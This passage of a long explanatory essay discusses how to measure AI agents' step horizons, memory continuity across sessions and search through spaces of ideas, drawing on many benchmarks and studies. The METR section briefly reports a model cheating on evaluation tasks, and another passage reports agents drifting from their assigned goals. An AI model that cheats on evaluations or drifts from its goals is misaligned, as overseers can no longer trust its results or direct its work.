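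Part of the collapse comes from measuring size in disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the success rate falls steeply even if the error rate per move is constant. With an error rate of 1% per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and 0.003% with 10. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything, because Claude's error rate depended on the size of the puzzle. It solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, and it made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

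Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they were highly accurate, though there were few trials. He also pointed out that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't get across with a boat that holds three, but Apple still counted those puzzles as failures by the models.

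According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that his reply, written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, was a joke filled with errors. Its objections may still hold, and the one about River Crossing is correct. Apple's revised paper leaves out the unsolvable puzzles but reports that models mostly failed even the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

The objection about length is much weaker. The later version of Lawsen's reply concedes that most models collapse before 9 disks, far below the token limit, and suggests that they choose to stop early. But a model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks.

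Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. In ten attempts at each size, it still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat that held three. The smaller puzzle has very few valid solutions, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty when a model also has to find the plan.

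Lawsen's 15-disk program shows that a model knows the method, while a list of all 32,767 moves would show that it can carry the method out. Shojaee and colleagues compare using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model apart from the agent built around it. Measuring how long a dependency chain a model can follow requires a test like Apple's, but someone who only needs the moves should use the program.

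The wider conclusion about fundamental barriers doesn't follow from either. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers had long argued both that such limits exist and that they matter little in practice, so one more paper should change few minds.

### A million moves by splitting and voting

In November 2025, however, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a perfect solution to the same puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

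The MAKER system makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. It never receives the rest of the history, so the context stays short and old mistakes don't accumulate in it. MAKER asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.

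Voting helps because independent mistakes seldom coincide. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the horizon at 50% success grows from 69 steps to about 2,300. This estimate is pessimistic because it counts two wrong votes as a failure even when they differ from each other. In that case there is no majority, and the system can ask again.

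Requiring a lead of k votes is stronger still. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right one wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and a lead of three, about one decision in a million goes wrong, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini got about one move in a thousand wrong in replies of normal length, so a lead of three was enough.

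MAKER splits the task before voting because voting on whole solutions wouldn't work. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that had to list 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so a vote would almost never include two correct lists.

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. If half of a model's mistakes came from steps it always gets wrong, voting couldn't fix those, and three votes would extend the horizon from 69 steps to only about 136. Meyerson and colleagues checked for such steps by running the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced how often the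 first two votes on a move were both wrong.

Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only marginally in their adding task. One likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same record, including its earlier mistakes, so their errors weren't independent. In addition, models that had to answer directly usually failed when a turn contained two words, and voting can't produce the right answer if most of the votes are wrong.

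MAKER's task was also unusually convenient because the strategy and the current position determine every move, and two correct answers always match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight, which includes coming up with the strategy, and leave insight largely to future work. Working through a payment log resembles the puzzle, but finding the cause of the double debit doesn't, because nobody knows the steps beforehand and several next steps may be reasonable.

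### How often people slip

People make mistakes in long procedures too. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but they didn't measure this. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook in 1983 that engineers have long used to assess nuclear power plants. For written procedures with more than ten items, it puts the chance of skipping any one item at 0.3% if the operator correctly ticks items off and 1% if not. By the formula above, these rates give horizons of about 231 and 69 items at 50% success. The handbook's rates are estimates based partly on expert judgement, and they cover only omissions.

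Measured error rates are higher for more demanding steps. In experiments reviewed by Raymond Panko, people building spreadsheets typically made errors in a few per cent of the cells. At an error rate of 3%, the horizon is about 23 cells. As in the payment log, a wrong cell can spoil every later one that depends on it.

People do something similar to voting when they repeat a task and compare the results. In a 2011 experiment by Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace, 195 students typed in sheets of data using different methods. Those who entered the data once and checked it by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who entered everything twice and resolved the differences. Someone who types a 7 as a 1 is unlikely to repeat the mistake in the same place, but may well overlook it when reading.

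GPT-5's implied error rate of 0.01% per addition is lower than these rates, which suggests that it was already more reliable than an unaided person at simple mechanical steps. The implied rate for gpt-oss-120b on MD5, between 0.25% and 0.8% per call, is about the same as the handbook's figures for people. Both comparisons are loose, because skipping a checklist item, filling in a spreadsheet cell and copying four long numbers involve different amounts of work. For the payment log, the bank could compare its own staff with the agent directly by giving both the same invented logs of 50, 500 and 5,000 events, with notes allowed. The tester would record where each made the first mistake and whether they found it before handing in the result.

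### Dividing the credit

The results above come from tests that left very different amounts of work to the model:

| Test | What the researchers or the software supplied | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Rules, and in one version the algorithm | Found and listed all the moves in one answer | First mistake at around move 100 with 10 disks |
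| Sinha and colleagues, adding | Plan and values | Looked up values and kept the total | 2,176 additions at 80% success (GPT-5) |
| Pai and Xian, MD5 with exact tools | Instructions and arithmetic | Ordered the calls and carried the numbers | 196 calls in 21 of 34 completed runs |
| Meyerson and colleagues, Tower of Hanoi | Strategy, splitting, voting and discarding | Made one move per call | 1,048,575 moves without an error |

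The whole system produced the million-move solution, not the model alone. Even in short, separate calls, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has a horizon of about 700 moves without voting. Reaching a million moves also took engineers who knew how to divide the puzzle and software that compared the votes.

The choice of model still matters, mainly because it affects how many calls are needed. According to the voting formula, a model that was right only 60% of the time would also have a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, provided its errors were independent and each move had only one wrong alternative. It would need a lead of 42 votes and about 210 calls per move, whereas GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of three votes and just over three calls per move. Under the same conditions, if a model is right less than 50% of the time, more voting makes the wrong answer more likely to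 win.

The vendor should therefore report the agent's step horizon twice, first with one attempt per step and no voting, then with its full harness. The bank can compare the first figure with that of one programmer working alone with notes, but it should compare the second with that of a team that uses checklists and does the work twice. If the vendor's engineers had to divide the payment log into steps by hand, the bank should also ask who would do that for the next problem.

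## Testing continuity across hours, days and sessions

MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi without remembering anything, because each move depended only on where the disks were. But on day 15 of a three-week search for the double debit, an agent needs to know what it ruled out on day 3, whether those conclusions still hold, and what the bank originally asked it to do.

Writers on machine minds use "continuity" for two different things. Upreti and colleagues mean behaviour in which a system stands by a fact it has stated until new information changes it, and notices when new information contradicts it. *A Cognitive Architecture for Machine Consciousness and Artificial Superintelligence* (Reser, 2023) uses the word to mean that each set of items active in a mind shares members with the set before it.

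Either can exist without the other. A man with a perfect diary who can't form new memories may keep every appointment, even though little connects his thoughts from one hour to the next. A daydreamer may have thoughts that follow smoothly from one another and still miss an appointment.

### Continuity as overlap

In Reser's model, working memory changes gradually. If it holds three items, it might go from A, B, C to B, C, D and then to C, D, E, rather than replacing all three at once. A programmer thinking about the double debit, heavy traffic and the retry queue might drop heavy traffic, add the time-out setting, and reconsider the other two in light of that setting.

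The active items together activate related long-term memories, and the memory that receives the most activation joins the set. Items stay in the set only as long as they keep receiving activation. Reser argues that a mind can work towards a solution by repeating this search with a slightly different set each time. He attributes the items' persistence to neurons that keep firing for seconds and synapses that stay strengthened for minutes or hours.

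One way to measure the overlap is

overlap = (items in both states) / (items in the earlier state)

which is 2/3 in this example. After three steps, however, the set is D, E, F and nothing remains of the original. High overlap at every step therefore doesn't prevent a mind from losing its goal. Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, would handle this by giving a language model a small workspace in which the goal and other essential items have protection from removal.

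He expects machines to surpass people by keeping more items active for longer, so that each search draws on more of the past. He also notes that information from far enough back stops improving predictions. For example, payment records from before the bank installed its current software may not help explain the fault.

This is a single author's proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works as a basis for machine thought. Reser suggests recording many neurons at once to see whether the contents of working memory can change partially, and then whether they do so constantly. He thinks it is unclear whether existing brain imaging could conclusively support the idea. *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (2025) provides some related evidence from brain scans of 219 people listening to stories. Language models predicted the brain activity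 well only with context windows of up to a few dozen words, and the study concludes that the brain builds up longer context incrementally. That fits gradual updating, but it doesn't show that the items overlap as Reser describes or that a machine would think better if they did.

### What a language model carries forward

Reser argues that a language model lacks this kind of continuity. He thinks its continuity comes instead from an "external record", the text so far, which it consults again for every token. He accepts that the model refines its vectors from layer to layer while producing one token, but thinks it carries no compact working state forward to the next. He sees scratchpads, running summaries and to-do lists as attempts to make up for this.

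A model does carry something forward. As it processes text, it keeps the key and value vectors of each token at every attention layer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this store, the *key-value cache*, saves the model from processing the whole text again for every new token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the cache as the model's memory state:

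(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here h_t is the cache after token t, x_t is the new token, and o_t is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. A standard model only adds to the cache, so everything in one state is still there in the next. By the formula above, the overlap is 100%, which is more than Reser's model requires of a brain.

A standard model could recompute everything in its cache from the text, so Reser dismisses the cache as just a way to make rereading faster. But one of his examples of a real internal state is the Kalman filter, a method for estimating something like an aircraft's position from successive measurements, and anyone who had all the measurements could recompute its estimate too. The filter differs from the cache because it reduces the past to a few numbers and discards the rest, while the cache grows with every token.

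His better point is that a model's attention can move to an entirely different part of the text from one token to the next, because nothing forces a small set of items to stay in use. He concedes in the 2023 article that the context window changes incrementally. The disagreement is therefore mostly about selecting which items stay in use, and engineers can add that to a model. Microsoft's Memento method is used to train models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary of each finished block. The model can then no longer attend to the block, and the block's cache entries are deleted. Because the model wrote the summary while it could still attend to the block, the summary's cached vectors may contain more information than its words do. If so, the model couldn't fully rebuild its state by rereading the remaining text.

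To connect his idea to behaviour, Reser suggests interrupting a system with distractions, changes of topic or long, irrelevant tool output, then measuring whether it returns to its earlier line of thought without a reminder. He predicts that a system with protected items would recover better. If it didn't, his kind of continuity would matter little for an agent's work.

### How people lose the thread

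Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and later relearning them. After 20 minutes, relearning a list took 58% less time than learning it the first time. The time saved fell to 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after a month, so most of the loss came early. A programmer would remember her own discoveries much better than nonsense syllables, but she would probably also lose more detail on the first night than on the tenth.

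People's attention declines within a single session. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined only slowly after that. The task was dull and the signals were rare, so it resembles monitoring payments more than searching for a fault.

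Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and Zach Hambrick reported in 2014 that interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in a sequence of steps, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The effects of lost sleep build up over days. In a 2003 study, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted people to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. Those with six hours or less ended up with lapses of attention and memory problems as bad as after one or two nights without sleep, but were mostly unaware of how impaired they were.

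Sleep restores people's attention. It can also consolidate material they have held for hours in a *long-term working memory* into long-term memory, according to The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking*. Restarting an agent doesn't consolidate anything.

### How agents lose it

The key-value cache normally disappears when the session ends. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, therefore classifies it as working memory by default, and as long-term memory only when a system stores it and reuses it across sessions. Some services reuse the cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves computation but doesn't help an agent whose harness has lost the text.

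Agents can also lose information through summaries. These losses compound, so if each summary drops 5% of the useful facts that remain, only about 60% are left after ten rounds. An agent often can't predict which facts will matter, and after the summary has replaced the original, it may not detect that anything is missing. *Learning to Remember* recommends checking what a method silently discards and whether later steps needed it.

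Some failures occur even when no information is missing. Upreti and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that fixes a failing test by changing `<` to `<=`, then encounters another error and undoes part of its own fix by restoring the `<`. Each edit might look reasonable by itself, but the agent has failed to keep track of what it already changed.

Goals can drift too. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing aims. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some extent. An agent at the bank might start by looking for the cause of the double debit and end up tidying unrelated code, with a good reason for every step.

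### Testing recall over distance

Upreti and colleagues propose four signs of temporal continuity: recalling information as the distance from it grows, keeping commitments consistent, noticing contradictions without a prompt, and tracking several things whose histories are mixed together. A tester would measure these by varying the distance, planting contradictory facts and extending the session beyond the context window. The proposal includes no benchmark results.

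The tester should vary the distance differently for people and machines, because time affects them differently. A person forgets overnight, but a saved file stays the same over a weekend. For an agent, the tester should separately vary the number of tokens, sessions and summaries, and for a person, the number of hours and the amount of other work done in between. Longer inputs also reduce accuracy on their own, so some versions of the test should keep the total length constant.

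LongMemEval, a widely used memory test, has 500 questions. *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) describes each as embedded in a history of more than 50 sessions. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes the most revealing questions as those about facts that have since changed or about when something was true. Some other questions have no answer in the history, and the system should decline to answer them.

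However, *Stashbird* (2026) puts the usual version at roughly 115,000 tokens per question. A model with a million-token window can read the whole history at once, so a high score no longer shows that the model can preserve anything between sessions. Testing this requires either a history longer than the window or software that deletes the earlier sessions and leaves the agent only its own notes.

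*Stashbird* also uses tests based on group conversations, in which people sometimes talk while the agent is absent. These tests are closer to the agent's work at the bank, where a colleague might change the retry queue on day 9 without telling it.

### Testing whether old facts give way to new ones

The change may not even contradict the old note directly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that now recommends a bicycle route has failed to update. Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases, with conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three kinds of question about each:

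- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Misleading:** since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Practical:** what would be a good commuting plan for this week?

In half of the cases, the old and new information concern the same fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. These are the percentages of good answers:

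| Case and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct | 92 | 76 | 35 | 91 |
| Same fact, misleading | 30 | 4 | 2 | 78 |
| Same fact, practical | 71 | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| Related fact, direct | 69 | 42 | 9 | 89 |
| Related fact, misleading | 14 | 3.5 | 2 | 75 |
| Related fact, practical | 55 | 23 | 17 | 43 |
| Average | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 68.0 |

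Gemini had the whole conversation in its context and, when asked directly, could usually identify that the user's situation had changed. But when a question assumed the old situation, it mostly answered without correcting the assumption. A programmer who asks the bank's agent "Since the retry queue is fine, where should I look next?" might therefore get an answer based on a note that the agent could have identified as out of date.

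CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks old notes when new information arrives rather than when a question is asked. It marks each old note as current, out of date or uncertain, and also checks related notes. It uses GPT-4o-mini, which averaged only 8.7% on the test without CUPMEM. Most of the gain came on direct and misleading questions, and CUPMEM did worse than Gemini at applying the change in practice. CUPMEM also had an advantage because Chao and colleagues wrote the test.

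Ordinary memory software often retrieved the new information but didn't use it. LightMem, the best of five existing systems tested, retrieved the relevant update for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions, but it failed 99% of the misleading questions for which it had the update. When storing new information, LightMem often retrieved the conflicting old note, but it classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing changes.

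Some of the "correct" answers in *STALE* are debatable. In one example, the user has settled in Portland and later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The system is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. Chao and colleagues had experts review every case, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with people 95.8% of the time. However, they don't report how people score on the test itself. People also accept false assumptions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Until people take the same test, Gemini's 30% doesn't show that it is worse than people at resisting a false premise.

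*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of testing to conversations that span weeks or months. Its score deducts points when a system relies on information that is no longer valid. The four language models and six memory agents tested often made this mistake, and the memory agents improved results only marginally.

### Scoring what stays and what changes

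Suppose the bank gives the vendor's agent 40 commitments, such as "Don't restart the server during business hours" or "Send the daily report to Maria". During a month of simulated work, 30 remain valid and 10 change. At the end, the agent has kept 27 of the valid ones and correctly updated 6 of the others. Its pooled score is

(27 + 6) / 40 = 82.5%

which hides a large difference between 90% retention and 60% updating. The same score can also describe an agent with the opposite weakness:

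| Agent | Valid commitments kept | Changed commitments updated | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 82.5% |
| One that never changes a note | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 75% |
| One that changes too much | 23 of 30 (77%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 82.5% |

If only 2 of the 40 commitments had changed, an agent that never updates anything would score 95%. The bank should therefore include many changed commitments, and the two rates should be reported separately. With 6 successful updates out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the updating rate runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 69%.

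Tests with planted contradictions need a similar pair of scores. An agent that flags every new message will catch every contradiction, so the tester should also plant harmless changes and count how often the agent flags them. The d′ formula from the N-back test can combine the hit and false-alarm rates.

### Long simulated jobs

A simulated job tests continuity along with the other skills the job requires. In Vending-Bench, published by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A full run uses more than 20 million tokens, far more than any tested model could take in at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its initial $500 into about $2,200 on average but lost money in its worst run. A single human player finished with about $840.

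Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that memory limits had caused them. These models are old, but the result shows why a low profit isn't enough to diagnose a memory failure. In TRIP-Bench, a newer test, agents complete long tasks with up to 15 user messages and more than 150 tool calls. Success was at most 50% on the easier tasks and below 10% on the hardest, but Upreti and colleagues point out that this score also doesn't show which part of the agent failed.

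To help find out why an agent fails, a tester could run the same job three times, changing only the agent's memory: once with its normal memory, once with a perfect set of notes supplied at the start of each session, and once with all notes deleted between sessions. If perfect notes greatly improve the result, the agent has trouble keeping or updating information. If they make little difference, the problem is probably its judgement or execution.

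### METR's time horizon

Claims about how long an agent can work often cite the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then tests how often a model succeeds and fits a curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

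where t is the human time for a task and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", though it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were much more uncertain. The horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another scoring rule. At 40 hours a week, that range runs from about a day and a half of work to more than six and a half weeks, so the vendor shouldn't quote any of these figures without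 the scoring rule. METR doesn't regard them as robust, and its tracker listed no newer measurement as of 2 September 2026.

Even a precise time horizon would not isolate temporal continuity. It measures how long a task takes a human, but the agent may finish in an hour, in a single session, with the entire record still in its context window. The agent may also succeed because it types quickly or already knows a library that a person has to look up. METR's tasks are largely self-contained, whereas three weeks at the bank involve colleagues, changing instructions and discoveries that affect later work.

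A tester could measure continuity by running each of these tasks twice, once in a single session and once with forced restarts that leave the agent only its notes. The drop in the time horizon would measure how much the agent loses when it has to carry work across sessions. People could also do the tasks both ways, with a night's sleep at each restart.

### Eleven days on Bun

Agents have also worked on real projects for days. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, described an eleven-day rewrite of it by AI agents under human supervision. Because the result was a real program, this is better evidence of practical usefulness than a simulated shop, but it is weaker evidence that an agent can maintain its own goals and knowledge for eleven days.

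A rewrite is unusually easy to resume after an interruption. The old program shows what the new one has to do, the finished code shows how much is done, and tests can reveal many mistakes. An agent that remembers nothing of the previous day can recover much of what it needs from these. The bank's investigation leaves fewer traces, because ruling out the retry queue doesn't change any code.

The supervisors may also have supplied some of the continuity. If a supervisor noticed an agent repeating an abandoned approach and told it to stop, the project stayed on course because the supervisor remembered. Sumner also has an interest in the result, since Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025. To separate the agents' contribution from the supervisors', an outside evaluator would need a log of every restart and correction, and ideally a second rewrite of similar size with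 less supervision.

### Learning after deployment

A programmer who has spent three weeks on the double debit will probably find the next fault in the same system faster, even if she has lost her notes. A deployed language model usually can't improve this way, because its weights stay fixed. The memory systems in *STALE* all used GPT-4o-mini and differed only in how they stored and retrieved information, so their scores measure note-keeping and don't show whether experience made the model itself better at the job.

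*Learning to Remember* notes that changes to the weights usually last longer than anything in the key-value cache. Weight changes are also harder to undo than notes. If an agent's belief that the retry queue was safe were stored in its weights, nobody could correct it by deleting a line from a file. Training the agent on the bank's system might also make it worse at other work.

To test for learning, the bank could let the agent investigate ten faults with feedback, then give it ten new faults that have similar causes but need different repairs. A fresh copy and an experienced copy without its notes should attempt the new faults too. If the experienced copy does no better than the fresh one, everything the agent gained was in its notes. If the experienced copy does better, its weights or some other stored state must have changed, and the bank should also retest it on old tasks to see what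 it has lost.

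## Testing search through large spaces of ideas

An agent with perfect notes on what it has ruled out still won't explain the double debit if it never thinks of the true cause. The developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's debugging study thought of only about two causes per defect, while a language model can list hundreds in a few minutes. But the items on that list may be variations on a few ideas, and someone still has to identify the correct cause.

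### What a space of ideas is

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having a new idea. *Exploratory* creativity stays within accepted rules, as when the programmer assumes that one component of the payment system is faulty and considers each in turn. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together. The programmer might remember that airlines sometimes sell one seat twice and wonder whether the bank has the same problem. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. The programmer might drop the assumption that one component is faulty and ask whether two correct components can produce an error when they interact.

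Peter Gärdenfors gave such spaces a geometry in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Each idea is a point, and each dimension is a quality in which ideas can differ. Colours, for example, differ in hue, saturation and brightness. A natural concept such as "red" fills a convex region, so every shade between two reds is also red. The distance between two ideas x and y can be written as

d(x, y) = √(Σ w_i (x_i − y_i)²)

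where x_i and y_i are their positions on dimension i, and w_i is how much that dimension matters at the moment. Exploring means visiting new points. One way to transform the space is to add a dimension.

A well-known puzzle shows how much an added dimension can help. It asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A person could try arrangements almost indefinitely, but thinking about colour shows that it's impossible, because every domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners were the same colour. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon found in 1990 that people solved the puzzle sooner when labels on the squares drew attention to the difference between the two kinds of square.

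The geometry suits colours because psychologists can work out the dimensions from people's judgements of similarity. Nobody has a list of dimensions for software faults or mathematical proofs, so a tester can't measure what share of the space a system has covered and has to count attempts and distinct ideas instead.

### Four parts of a search

A search can fail in four places, and each needs its own test:

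| Part | How it fails | A test for the double debit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The true cause never comes up | Check whether it is among the first 20 suggestions |
| Judging | The true cause comes up, but the searcher rejects it | Supply a list that includes it and ask for the likeliest |
| Remembering | The searcher returns to ideas already ruled out | Count repeated suggestions |
| Changing the space | The searcher looks thoroughly in the wrong place | Use faults that no single component explains, with and without a hint |

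Suppose the agent's suggestions include the true cause of 90% of invented faults, and when the true cause is listed, the agent picks it 30% of the time. It will find about 27% of the causes. If its suggestions always included the true cause, it would still find only 30%, but if it picked correctly twice as often, it would find 54%. A vendor who advertises how many ideas its agent generates may therefore be improving the step with less room for gain.

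### How far people look ahead

Board games let researchers measure human search closely. Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. There are 36 × 35 × 34 × 33, or about 1.4 million, ways to play just the first four moves, so people can't consider them all.

The researchers fitted a computer model of search to each player's moves. The model scores a position by features such as three pieces in a row, searches further along the most promising lines, drops the poor ones and sometimes misses a feature. They estimated each player's planning depth as how far ahead the fitted model searches. The model also predicted people's response times and eye movements, which is some evidence that its search resembles theirs.

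Planning depth increased with experience, both in the laboratory and among more than a million players of a mobile version of the game. That link had been in doubt since the 1940s, when Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters barely looked further ahead than good amateurs but considered better moves. But these depths are estimated with a model, and a different model of the same moves could give different estimates.

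### Links between unconnected literatures

Scientists' ideas are limited by what they have read. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that studies of fish oil reported thinner blood and less clumping of platelets, while studies of Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, reported thicker blood and more clumping. The two sets of studies hardly ever cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with the syndrome. A small controlled trial in 1989 supported his proposal, but only for patients whose syndrome had no other underlying disease.

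This is combinational creativity, where fast reading should help a machine most. Pairing 10,000 research topics gives about 50 million combinations, far more than any person could consider, but almost all are useless. If 500 are worth a trial, a filter that wrongly passes 1% of the rest leaves about 500,000 bad suggestions. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later wrote software that listed the terms two literatures had in common, and they left the judging to people.

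### How AlphaZero searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, combines all four parts of a search. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To choose a move, AlphaZero repeats these steps, 800 times per move during training:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move, and then the highest-scoring reply, until reaching a position it hasn't examined.
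2. Run the network on that position.
3. Add the position to the record, and use its estimated result to update the average for every move on the way there.

It then plays a move, favouring those it tried most often. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict how often the search tried each move and how the game ended, so the next search starts from better predictions.

The score in step 1 is

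Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much to favour neglected moves. With c = 1 and N = 100, three moves might compare like this:

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.36 |
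| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |

The search tries C next because C is still untested, even though the network rates it low. If the result looks bad, say −0.4, C's score falls to about −0.15 and the search goes back to A.

In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018 against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero therefore succeeded by proposing better moves and judging positions better. It also had an advantage that few searches have, because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won.

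### Teaching its concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had ideas that people lacked. They looked for directions in the network's internal vectors that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn from examples of it.

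Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. In the first phase each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. These are their scores, with the number of correct answers that the percentages imply:

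| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. One concept included advancing a pawn in front of one's own king to open lines on that side of the board, although this breaks an ordinary rule of safety. One grandmaster, who called the plan "not natural", went from solving none of four puzzles on that concept to solving two of four.

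The study was small, and nearly half of the improvement came from the first grandmaster. It also had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players could have improved by learning what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose. However, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

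The result slightly supports Deutsch's side of the universal-explainer dispute, since people could learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. But Schut and colleagues had selected concepts that were easy to teach to another system. AlphaZero may have others that no grandmaster could learn, and this method would have discarded them.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

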